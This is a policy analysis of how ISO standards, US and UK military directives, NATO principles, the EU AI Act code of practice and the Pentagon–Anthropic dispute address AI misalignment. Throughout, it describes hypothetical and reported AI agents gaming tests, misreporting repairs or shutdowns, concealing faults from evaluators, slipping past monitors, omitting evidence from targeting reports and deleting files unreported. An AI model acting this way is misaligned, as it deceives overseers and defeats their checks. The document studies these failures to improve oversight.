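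| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | the agent makes the tests pass without repairing the program |
| Trigger | the agent cannot pass a test honestly |
| Possible effect | the hospital's program calculates a wrong drug dose |
| Safety requirement | the agent has no write access to the test files, and a second set of tests stays hidden from it |

Every part of this requirement is easier to check than "the agent shall pursue the outcome that its developer intended". The analyst doesn't have to settle whether a program can have goals. The requirement can have an owner and a pass condition, and it applies whatever caused the agent to tamper with tests. For writing a standard, the translation therefore corrects a vagueness in the original concept of misalignment.

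It covers the source of a hazard less completely than it first appears to, because the entry deals with only one thing the agent might do. An agent that has learned to produce clean reports might also delete a log or misstate what it did, and a list of hazards doesn't show that these behaviours have a common cause. In the British experiment, some models that had learned to cheat at programming went on to frame a colleague. An analyst who also suspected a misaligned objective might have had reason to look for such behaviour, but one who thought only about faulty software would not.

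### Safeguards and selection

Concealment makes likelihood hard to estimate. Khlaaf concedes that nobody can yet determine probabilities of failure for AI systems, because a model's design determines "only how it learns, not what it learns". She also warns against methods borrowed from hardware, where parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Software fails systematically, meaning that the same flaw produces the same failure whenever the conditions recur.

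A learned fault can be worse than systematic, since training may select for whatever the safeguards miss. Suppose there are 100 ways to fake a repair. A human reviewer catches 90 of them, a monitoring program also catches 90, and their misses are unrelated. Each misses one in ten, so about one way in the hundred gets past both:

100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1

If the agent picked its fakes at random, 1% would get through. Suppose training penalises every fake that either safeguard catches and rewards the one that neither catches. The agent gradually settles on that one, so the share of its fakes that get through rises from 1% towards 100%, although the reviewer and the monitor are exactly as good as before. The agent doesn't need to plan this. A more capable agent is more likely to come across the fake that works, which is how growth in capability affects the calculation.

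Hazard analysis can respond to this with controls such as locked files, which still work because they don't rely on catching the agent. It can't respond by adding up detection rates. Analysts can also treat "the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test" as a separate hazard, but they would then have to repeat the analysis for each new model, and the likelihood would often remain unknown. A narrow operational design domain doesn't remove the problem, because a test and a real job can both fall inside it.

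ISO/IEC TS 8200 should be most helpful on AI systems that resist control. Under the specification, a system is controllable if it can represent its state to a controller and can accept and execute the controller's instructions. The specification treats the part that provides control as separate from the AI, which is a sound precaution because an AI might interfere with its controls. It also provides for testing that the controls work.

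However, both conditions describe abilities, which a misaligned agent may have but not use as intended. The coding agent can represent its state, but it falsely reports "repair complete". A controller who relies on that report will see nothing wrong, so the observation has to come from a log that the agent can't edit. TS 8200 says that with deep learning "unidentified states can always exist", but it attributes this to the range of possible outputs, not to a system misreporting its state.

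The specification defines an "out of control state" as an unsafe state in which the system "cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions". Its examples of causes include interrupted communication and limited resources. The definition does not cover an agent that is ordered to stop, finishes its task first and then reports that it stopped at once, because that agent was able to obey throughout. It would cover this agent if "cannot" were changed to "does not".

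## Military rules and ethics guidance

Unlike ISO committees, armed forces can order their own people to follow a rule. The main US rule on weapons that choose their own targets is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 version aims to reduce the likelihood and harm of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target.

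### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With both kinds, the people in charge must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this phrase has lacked a clear definition.

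The testing rules require testers to try a weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary that adapts, and to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". The weapon must complete each engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request more input from the operator. When engineers change the software, testers must check that critical safety features still work.

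Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before troops use them. At the second review, the officials verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. If the weapon's algorithm changes substantially, it needs a new review. Supervised systems that defend a base or a ship against incoming attacks are exempt, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

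This makes someone responsible for the review, requires evidence and calls for a decision, which is more than NIST's framework does. It is unclear how often the review has been used. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 report by the Congressional Research Service, which knew of no weapon that had gone through the review under the directive's 2012 version. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons. The revision that month lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 but, as Breaking Defense reports, imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

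### A gun and a language model

Suppose engineers train a gun to defend a base against drones, and every hostile drone in the training simulation comes from the east. The gun learns to fire at whatever approaches from the east. The game character that ran past the coin had the same fault. The training scores don't reveal the fault, but testers can expose it on a test range by sending a friendly drone from the east and a hostile one from the north. The gun will shoot the friendly drone and ignore the hostile one.

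The directive suits this weapon well. The gun does only one thing, everyone can see the result, and it can't detect that it is being tested. If testers miss a fault, the limits on time and area still contain some of the damage. The definition of an unintended engagement also helps because it depends on who was hit, so nobody has to prove what the gun's goal was.

An intelligence staff might use a language model to read surveillance reports and rank possible targets, with an officer approving each one. Under the directive, software that finds or prioritises targets for an operator can count as semi-autonomous, in which case the model would not need senior review. If the Pentagon treats the model as an office tool and not as part of a weapon, the directive doesn't apply. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software should count as a weapon system in its own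 right if it selects targets and decides when to strike.

The directive also excludes cyber capabilities. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies covered them and that the department saw no need to add them to the directive. But software agents have the most freedom to act in cyber operations, and Milo Medin of the Defense Innovation Board had already called these operations the harder case for an off switch.

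Even if the directive did apply to the targeting model, its central definition might not. Suppose developers trained the model on officers' approvals, and it learned that officers approve confident recommendations more readily, so it starts leaving out evidence that a building is a school. If an officer approves the strike, the building is arguably a target that the operator intended, even though the officer relied on a report the model had distorted. The directive has no separate term for this case.

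Realistic testing is the right response to concealment because a convincing exercise is harder to recognise as a test, but it has limits. A language model is harder to fool than an automated gun because it can read the exercise documents and may detect invented place names or a scenario that is too tidy.

The directive defines failure broadly, including any inability of a system "to perform as intended or designed". It lists several causes: human error, poor interaction between people and machines, malfunctions, lost communications, coding errors, enemy action and unanticipated situations. The Federation of American Scientists quoted a very similar list from the 2012 version. The list is open-ended, so a learned objective could be added to it. But an engineer who used it as a checklist would examine the operators, the enemy and the code, and could miss misalignment because a misaligned model's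 code may have no errors.

### The toolkit, JSP 936 and NATO's principles

The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's five ethical principles, including the "governable" principle on switching systems off. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, released in November 2023, helps project teams apply these principles. Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It builds on five British principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. NATO adopted six principles in October 2021, covering lawfulness, responsibility, explainability, reliability, governability and bias.

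None of the three sets of principles, from the Pentagon, NATO and Britain, has a principle about what a system has learned to pursue. The British set comes closest, because it makes the people in charge responsible for reducing unintended harms that arise as a system learns or changes. NATO's governability principle follows the Pentagon's in calling for the ability to deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. All three sets treat bias, unreliability or surprising behaviour as the source of danger, and depend on well-informed people to deal with it. A team could investigate a learned objective under "reliability" or "understanding", but the principles would not prompt it to.

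The principles are also harder to apply than to adopt. Three years after adopting them, the Pentagon was still assigning people to work out how to test for them. The 2023 directive makes one under secretary responsible for "concrete, testable requirements for all non-AI elements" of a weapon. For the AI, it requires the same official to work with the Pentagon's AI office on testable requirements that would put the ethical principles into practice.

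### Alignment as a condition of readiness

Browne and Bailey (2025), of the US Air Force and the National Intelligence University, argue in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that the Pentagon should change how it decides that a technology is mature. Its existing scale runs from level 1 (basic principles observed) to level 9 (the system has worked in real operations). An AI model can reach level 7, a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

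Browne and Bailey propose adding five conditions: alignment, justified confidence, governance, data readiness and human readiness. They define alignment as how closely a system's "objectives, behavior, and outputs" match the goals, ethical constraints and rules of engagement that commanders set. For example, a munition that circles an area looking for targets should not "creatively" seek them outside its authorisation.

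Unlike the official principles, the definition names the system's objectives, which are the source of misalignment. It is also broad enough to count invented facts and biased data as alignment problems. The proposal covers only narrow systems under human supervision, and it has no official force.

Their suggested pass condition is that "extensive testing shows no violation of certain constraints", though they admit that complete assurance is arguably impossible. The condition allows no violations but doesn't specify how many tests are enough, which matters a great deal.

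If a system violates a constraint with probability *p* in each test, and the tests are independent, its chance of passing *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* tests without a violation, the upper limit on the violation rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3/*n*. So 3,000 tests without a violation would rule out rates above about 1 in 1,000 at that confidence level. A system that made 100,000 recommendations a year could pass all 3,000 tests and still violate the constraint about 100 times a year.

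That calculation assumes the system behaves the same way in tests as in the field. The table also includes a system that recognises 99% of tests and behaves perfectly in the ones it recognises.

| System | Violations in the field | Violations in tests | Chance of passing 300 tests | Chance of passing 3,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare fault | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 74% |
| Occasional fault | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 5% |
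| Frequent fault, mostly concealed | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 74% |

The system with the concealed fault is a hundred times as dangerous as the one with the rare fault, but both have the same chance of passing, however many tests of this kind the team runs. To tell them apart, the team would need tests that the system is less likely to recognise as tests, or a method like that of Højmark and colleagues, which changes what the model believes about its grader.

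The condition also gives a project team a reason to test less. A system that occasionally fails would probably pass a run of 300 tests but almost certainly not a run of 3,000. Anyone adopting the proposal would therefore have to set the number of tests in advance, and someone outside the project team should choose it.

Browne and Bailey accept an exception to the condition when the need is urgent. The military might then field a system that only partly meets one of the five criteria, as long as commanders know about the shortfall. In other cases, they write, a low score on alignment should stop the system until its developers correct it.

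### "Imperfect alignment"

On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth of the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, sent its leaders an AI strategy memorandum that reversed this emphasis. He told them that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026).

Hegseth doesn't define alignment, and the noun appears nowhere else in the six pages. The verb appears twice, both times about agreement between policies. The strategy is "aligned with" the White House's AI Action Plan, and existing AI guidance has to align with the memorandum. "Imperfect alignment" could therefore mean that offices haven't fully agreed on a plan, which is how managers often use the word. The technical meaning seems more likely, because Hegseth weighs the risks of deploying AI in that sentence and discusses how models should behave in a later paragraph. But the memorandum doesn't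 make clear which meaning he intended, and he gives no estimate of either risk.

In the later paragraph, headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", Hegseth promises "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism". He requires AI models to be free of ideological "tuning" that interferes with objectively truthful answers, and of usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. He gave the Pentagon's AI office 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity, and another official 180 days to put "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. He doesn't mention the five ethical principles.

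A benchmark for truthful answers could detect some misalignment, such as a model's habit of telling officers what they want to hear. But both demands concern what a developer deliberately puts into a model, so neither covers an unintended objective that the model picked up in training.

By contrast, officials now measure speed every month. The AI office must set metrics for "deployment velocity" and operational cycle time for seven leading projects and report them to the Deputy Secretary. One of these projects develops AI agents for tasks ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". The office also ranks a wider group of projects by speed and impact. The latest commercial models should reach users within 30 days of public release, which is to be "a primary procurement criterion". Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and on its effect on missions.

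There is no corresponding metric for alignment. The memorandum lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. On its face, that could include the testing rules in Directive 3000.09, although the directive has its own procedure for waiving senior review. Congress has enacted a provision on notification of such waivers, recorded in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

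The 30-day target also fits badly with the directive. A weapon built around a commercial language model could receive a substantially different algorithm several times a year. Each time, it would need new tests and possibly two rounds of senior approval, so either the weapon would keep an old model or the reviews would become very quick.

### The arguments over speed

Hegseth argues that military AI is a race. He says units that test new systems in the field can report problems within days, and developers can then send updates faster than an enemy adapts. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump adds that competitors are already deploying AI with little regard for human oversight. He also complains that earlier governments made the military dependent on single vendors.

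Neither document mentions that a rule delaying updates may keep a worse-behaved model in service. The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat less on complex tasks than their predecessors did, as Cawley reported. Delay can also lead directly to deaths, for instance if slow procurement leaves a base without a defence against drones.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and critic of the policy, wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum. Gallego (2026) warned that shorter testing could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that host countries might then restrict American bases. He also warned that adversaries might provoke such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. Liang reports that the Pentagon's office for operational testing faced a proposed budget cut of two thirds, just as a Senate committee wanted to expand its duties.

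Gallego asked Hegseth six questions about friendly fire, enemy manipulation, civilians and allies, but none about whether a system might have learned the wrong objective. On this subject, the policy's critics focus on the same dangers that the directive covers.

The argument for speed is strongest for faults that users notice. If a model misreads a type of vehicle, soldiers will see the mistake, and a monthly update is a good way to fix it. The argument is much weaker for faults whose results look good. A model that leaves out inconvenient evidence may be popular with its users, and high usage would then bring it more funding. The Pentagon also wants to give leading models to its three million staff, so a fault in one of them would appear in many offices at once.

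### The order to revise the directive

Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. The memorandum also addresses learned objectives more than the January strategy does. It requires national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", where steerability means the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives.

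The memorandum comes closer to the source of misalignment than any other military text in this section, because it reflects the fact that somebody has to shape what a system pursues. But steerability describes what the people in charge can do, and they may still get a result they didn't want, as did the developers of the boat-racing system, who shaped its behaviour very effectively. The memorandum takes its definition of AI from the statute that refers to "human-defined objectives".

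The deadline for revising the directive was 3 September. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* noted that week that it was about to pass. No revised directive was publicly known by 5 December 2026, so the 2023 version appears to remain in force.

Congress may write some of these rules into law. According to Liang, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would codify the senior review, require a way for humans to intervene, and set up a repository of failures, near misses and "unintended behavior". The repository could show patterns that no single unit would notice, but only if someone recognises the behaviour as unintended. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon.

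A related U.S. Senate bill (2026) would revise the "governable" principle so that human operators keep a means to deactivate systems that show "unintended or illegal behavior". This would restore the human role that Danny Hillis argued for in 2019 and that the Pentagon's adopted wording dropped. Deactivation would still depend on behaviour the system has already shown.

### The dispute with Anthropic

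The demand for "any lawful use" led to a conflict with Anthropic, whose Claude models the Pentagon had used since 2024. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The first prohibition was hard to define because, as *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) observes, there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons".

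Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the events described in the appeal court's opinion. On 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept "all lawful uses" within three days. Anthropic refused. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

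The department had another reason besides the refusal: an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the episode raised concerns that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding.

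The department acted under two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | federal district court, Northern District of California | early ruling for Anthropic |
| 8 April | federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. | refuses to suspend the designation under a 2018 law on procurement security |
| 27 August | Northern District of California | sets aside the designation under an older defence procurement law |
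| 25 September | appeals court, Washington, D.C. | upholds the exclusion under the 2018 law, by 2 votes to 1 |

The courts saw the case very differently. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record as "slim". In April, the appeals court had weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage military technology during a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The two final outcomes are still compatible. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions, which concerned a narrower definition of supply chain risk.

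The appeals court's reasoning bears on alignment because it treated a developer's influence over its model through training as enough to count as a security risk. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Anthropic said that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the department can't use systems that "remain trapped in amber". Good intentions made no difference, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

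Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law lists manipulation alongside acts such as sabotage, so she read the word as requiring deception or an intent to subvert. She thought it was not meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

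The majority's reasoning applies to every company that trains and updates a model. The ruling lets the Pentagon exclude one supplier on this ground without having to exclude them all, so in practice which developer's influence counts as dangerous depends on the disagreement over contract terms. The Pentagon's own 30-day target increases that influence, because developers shape the behaviour of each new model again.

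At the hearing in May, two of the judges had raised a different worry, which is closer to the technical concern because it is about the model and not the company. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as saying that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao as calling it "a fundamental black box". Replacing Claude with a competitor's model doesn't remove this problem, because nobody can read a competitor's learned objectives either.

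Developers also usually use their influence over a model to correct it when it is misaligned. Directive 3000.09 requires engineers to be able to reprogram a weapon when it shows unintended behaviour, and for a commercial model those engineers mostly work for the developer. Trump's June memorandum has a more workable rule than a ban. Under it, no company may be able to disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". This addresses secret changes, but it doesn't give the official who approves an update a way to know what the new version has learned.

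Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse thinks the court will probably grant the request because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). No decision had been made public by 5 December.

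### Whose intent

Defining misalignment by what developers or users intended works as long as both want the same thing. Suppose an analyst asks a model to combine the location records of thousands of Americans, which the Pentagon's lawyers consider lawful but the developer's contract prohibits. Whether the model complies or refuses, it goes against what either the developer or the user intended, so calling it misaligned only takes a side in their dispute.

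The government wants military models to follow the chain of command. MeriTalk reports that after the April ruling, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belongs to the Commander-in-Chief and the department, "not a tech company". Browne and Bailey likewise measure alignment against the intent of commanders. One good reason for this is that voters can remove a government but not a company's board. Another is that a commander needs to know that a tool won't stop working halfway through an operation.

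A developer also has reasons to set limits. It may know that its model isn't reliable enough to choose targets alone, and a limit on that use is like the maximum load a manufacturer sets for an aircraft. The meaning of "lawful" is also often disputed, and the department that wants to use the model is usually the first to decide what the law allows.

It seems right for a military AI model to follow the chain of command by default, with any limits written into the contract so the Pentagon can see them before it buys. The Pentagon can then negotiate over those limits or choose another supplier. A model that has learned to pursue a goal that neither side chose is a different kind of problem.

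A contract clause that requires "any lawful use" excludes a model that declines to select targets without human approval, even if the model behaves exactly as its developer said it would. The same clause admits a model that accepts every order but has learned to leave out evidence that makes officers hesitate. Realistic tests might expose that fault, but Directive 3000.09 requires them only if the model is part of a weapon.

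## The EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act, which excludes military systems, has two sets of duties that bear on misalignment. One applies to "high-risk" uses, such as ranking job applicants, scoring credit or running a medical device. The other applies to general-purpose models, the large models behind products like ChatGPT, whatever people use them for. An AI agent can fall under both because, as the European Commission explains in its online guidance, it is an AI system that typically contains a general-purpose model.

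### High-risk uses

The provider of a high-risk system must manage the known or reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system for its intended purpose. It must test the system against metrics and thresholds it sets in advance. The system must be accurate and robust enough for its purpose, and its overseers must be able to disregard its output or halt it with a "stop" button or similar control.

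Suppose a company trains a system to rank job applicants and rewards it whenever recruiters interview its top-ranked applicant. The system learns to write a glowing summary of whoever it ranks first. If the company measures accuracy by how often recruiters agree with the system, measured accuracy rises. The system is also robust, since it does the same thing every time. The recruiters can stop the system with a button, but they see no reason to do so.

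The words "reasonably foreseeable" could still cover this fault. If the company said it had never thought of the risk, a regulator could reply that specification gaming has been foreseeable for years and that the company should have looked for it.

How a company should look is a matter for European harmonised standards. A provider that follows one gets a legal presumption that it meets the duties the standard covers, so in practice the standards will settle most of the detail. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies for standards on ten subjects:

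- risk management
- data quality
- record-keeping
- transparency
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
- conformity assessment

The list does not include the goals a system has learned to pursue, though a committee could cover them under risk management or robustness. The standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025. The first draft to reach public enquiry, in October 2025, covered quality management.

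The high-risk duties are also delayed. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The delay gives the committees time to add an item on learned objectives.

### A recital and a code

The Act sets stricter duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

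The AI Act mentions misalignment in recital 110, part of its preamble. The recital lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that international approaches have identified. The text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Recital 110*, also describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities and reach. But a recital only guides the interpretation of a law and creates no duty of its own.

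The details are in a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired the drafting of its safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). They worked on it for nine months and received several rounds of comments from companies, civil society and other experts. In a statement printed with the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties.

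The chapter defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists misalignment first among the things that may give rise to this risk. An appendix lists ten propensities (a model's tendencies, as distinct from its abilities) that a provider should consider as sources of risk. These include misalignment with human intent, misalignment with human values, "lawlessness", power-seeking and colluding with other AI systems.

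| Feature | Where it appears in the chapter |
|---|---|
| Source | "misalignment with human intent" is the first propensity on the list |
| Concealment | the definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and under-performs |
| Resistance | "harmful resistance to goal modification" is a listed propensity |
| Growth | one mark of a systemic risk is that it increases with capabilities |

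None of the NIST, Pentagon or ISO texts covers all four. The chapter doesn't define "human intent", but it requires each provider to submit a specification of how it intends its model to operate, including the principles the model should follow and how it should rank conflicting instructions. A regulator can then at least compare the model's behaviour with that specification.

### From identification to reporting

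A provider that signs the chapter goes through the following steps before it releases a model.

1. It identifies the systemic risks. Four are compulsory for every model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.
2. It writes scenarios for each risk and evaluates the model's capabilities and propensities with state-of-the-art methods, including open-ended testing for behaviour nobody expected.
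3. It estimates the probability and severity of harm, in numbers or in words such as "moderate".
4. It decides whether the risks are acceptable under criteria that it has set itself, with a safety margin. If they aren't, it may not proceed.
5. It reduces the risks that are too high and repeats the assessment.
6. It sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report with its reasons, its test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

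Under the first step, a signatory cannot leave loss of control out of its assessment, which closes a gap in ISO/IEC 42001. The chapter also requires independent outside evaluators in most cases, with access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. It suggests 20 working days as a suitable period for most evaluations.

Some of the safeguards protect against the model itself. "Insider threats" include AI models as well as disgruntled employees, and providers must isolate a model so that it can't copy its own weights out of the company. Like Milo Medin's hardware cut-out, this isolation doesn't depend on what goals the model has learned.

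After release, providers keep monitoring the model and, if it is among their most capable, update the report at least every six months unless little has changed. They report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying out its own weights) within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within fifteen. Catching an agent faking a repair before anyone relied on it would probably not count as a serious incident, but providers also have to track patterns in near misses that may be connected to an incident.

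### Capabilities set the tier

In the fourth step, considering misalignment becomes optional. For each compulsory risk, a provider must define measurable tiers "in terms of model capabilities" and may add propensities.

Suppose two models can each disable a monitoring program nine times in ten when a tester asks them to. During ordinary work, the first does this once in 10,000 tasks and the second once in 100. If tiers were based on capability alone, both models would be in the same tier. The provider must consider its propensity results when it judges whether the risk is acceptable, so the second model's higher rate would be documented. But that rate wouldn't move the model into a higher tier, where stronger safeguards apply.

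The drafters had good reasons to start with capabilities. A model that can't disable the monitor poses no risk of doing so, whatever its tendencies, and a single successful attempt proves that it can. Tendencies are harder to measure because they change with the wording of a prompt or with a customer's further training. But capability tiers stop distinguishing between models as the technology improves. Once every leading model can disable the monitor, they are all in the same tier, even if they differ in how often they would do it and how well their safeguards hold.

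A provider can also skip some of the work, including outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher on capability benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and must have no "known differences" in propensities that would materially raise it. A provider that has barely tested either model's propensities will know of few differences. The chapter requires a margin for missing information, but the provider chooses its size. The earlier model may have gone on sale before the code existed, as long as nobody has reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

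The code is strong on ownership and evidence, because named executives answer for the risk and the AI Office receives the evidence. It is weaker on the pass condition, which the provider still writes itself.

### Who signed, and what the AI Office can do

The companies that signed the code in the summer of 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one relevant to misalignment. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

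A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that a provider may demonstrate compliance in other ways. But the code's list of propensities is not in the Act, so a company that hasn't signed could argue for a narrower interpretation of loss of control.

The AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists them by article: the office can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and demand access to it (92), order corrective measures (93) and impose fines (101). It can also have a model taken off the market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24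 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The office's powers are much stronger than those of a voluntary framework, but it may lack the staff to use them. The chairs had recommended a staff of 100 for its AI safety unit. Just before enforcement began, the unit that evaluates models had 36, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). That summer, Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into another firm's systems. He wanted the office to use its powers more actively.

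A provider would also be more likely to be fined for poor risk management than for a bad result. The duty is to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a provider that did both conscientiously would probably have a good defence if its model later turned out to be misaligned.

### Three meanings of alignment

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński argue in *Position* (2026) that researchers use "AI alignment" to mean at least three different aims, and that progress on one can set back another.

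The first, *task reliability*, means that a system does what its developers or users want. A chatbot that invents a citation is misaligned in this sense. *Social judiciousness* concerns a system's effects on society. A recommender that maximises clicks as its owner wished is misaligned in this sense if it makes people addicted or polarised. *Takeover avoidance* concerns what a very capable system would try to achieve, and whether it would hide its aims from people until they could no longer interfere.

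These aims can conflict. For example, training a model to make fewer false statements helps with reliability and misinformation, but Jha and colleagues point out that a more competent model with a better grasp of its own situation may also be better at scheming against its overseers or deliberately underperforming on a test. Training a model so that its written reasoning contains nothing objectionable carries a similar risk, since the model may learn to hide its intent.

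Jha and colleagues respond to the objection that the three ideals mostly agree in practice. They accept that filtering training data or bringing in outside testers can serve all three, but say someone still has to decide what the testers test for. They argue that the Act gives policymakers no principled way to choose, because its discussion of auditing doesn't separate the ideals. An audit for demographic bias and an audit for autonomous self-replication would both count as alignment audits, although they need quite different methods and staff.

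The criticism is only partly fair to the Act. Recital 110 lists self-replication and harmful bias as risks separate from alignment with human intent, and the code's list of propensities separates these risks further. However, the Act does not indicate which method suits which risk.

| Aim | Matching propensities in the code |
|---|---|
| Task reliability | lack of performance reliability; "hallucination" |
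| Social judiciousness | discriminatory bias; disregard for fundamental rights |
| Takeover avoidance | power-seeking; harmful resistance to goal modification |

The code also prioritises loss of control over bias by including only loss of control among its four compulsory risks. But the phrase "misalignment with human intent" is still ambiguous, because it fits the first aim as well as the third. A provider could fill that part of its report with scores for how well the model follows instructions. Those scores would be accurate and relevant to customers, but a deceptively aligned model would also do well on them. A short definition in the glossary, such as "the model pursues an objective that its developer did not intend", would remove the ambiguity.

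### Measuring a propensity

Capability tests measure whether a model succeeds at an assigned task, while propensity tests measure how often it takes an improper shortcut when one is available during ordinary work.

Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker includes a test of this kind for reward hacking and lists it under "loss of control". Agents from 20 models work through 25 scenarios, and a model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent was supposed to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

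OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating score, 0.8%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 had the second highest, 50.9%. Google and xAI both signed the safety chapter, but these scores don't put them in breach of it because the chapter sets no limit on cheating.

The spread shows that propensity can be measured and that it differs greatly between models on sale at the same time. Smaller differences mean less because the scores are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, for which Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. An average of 0.8% could also hide a rate of 20% in a single scenario. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them, though it pays for the public tests itself and publishes the results.

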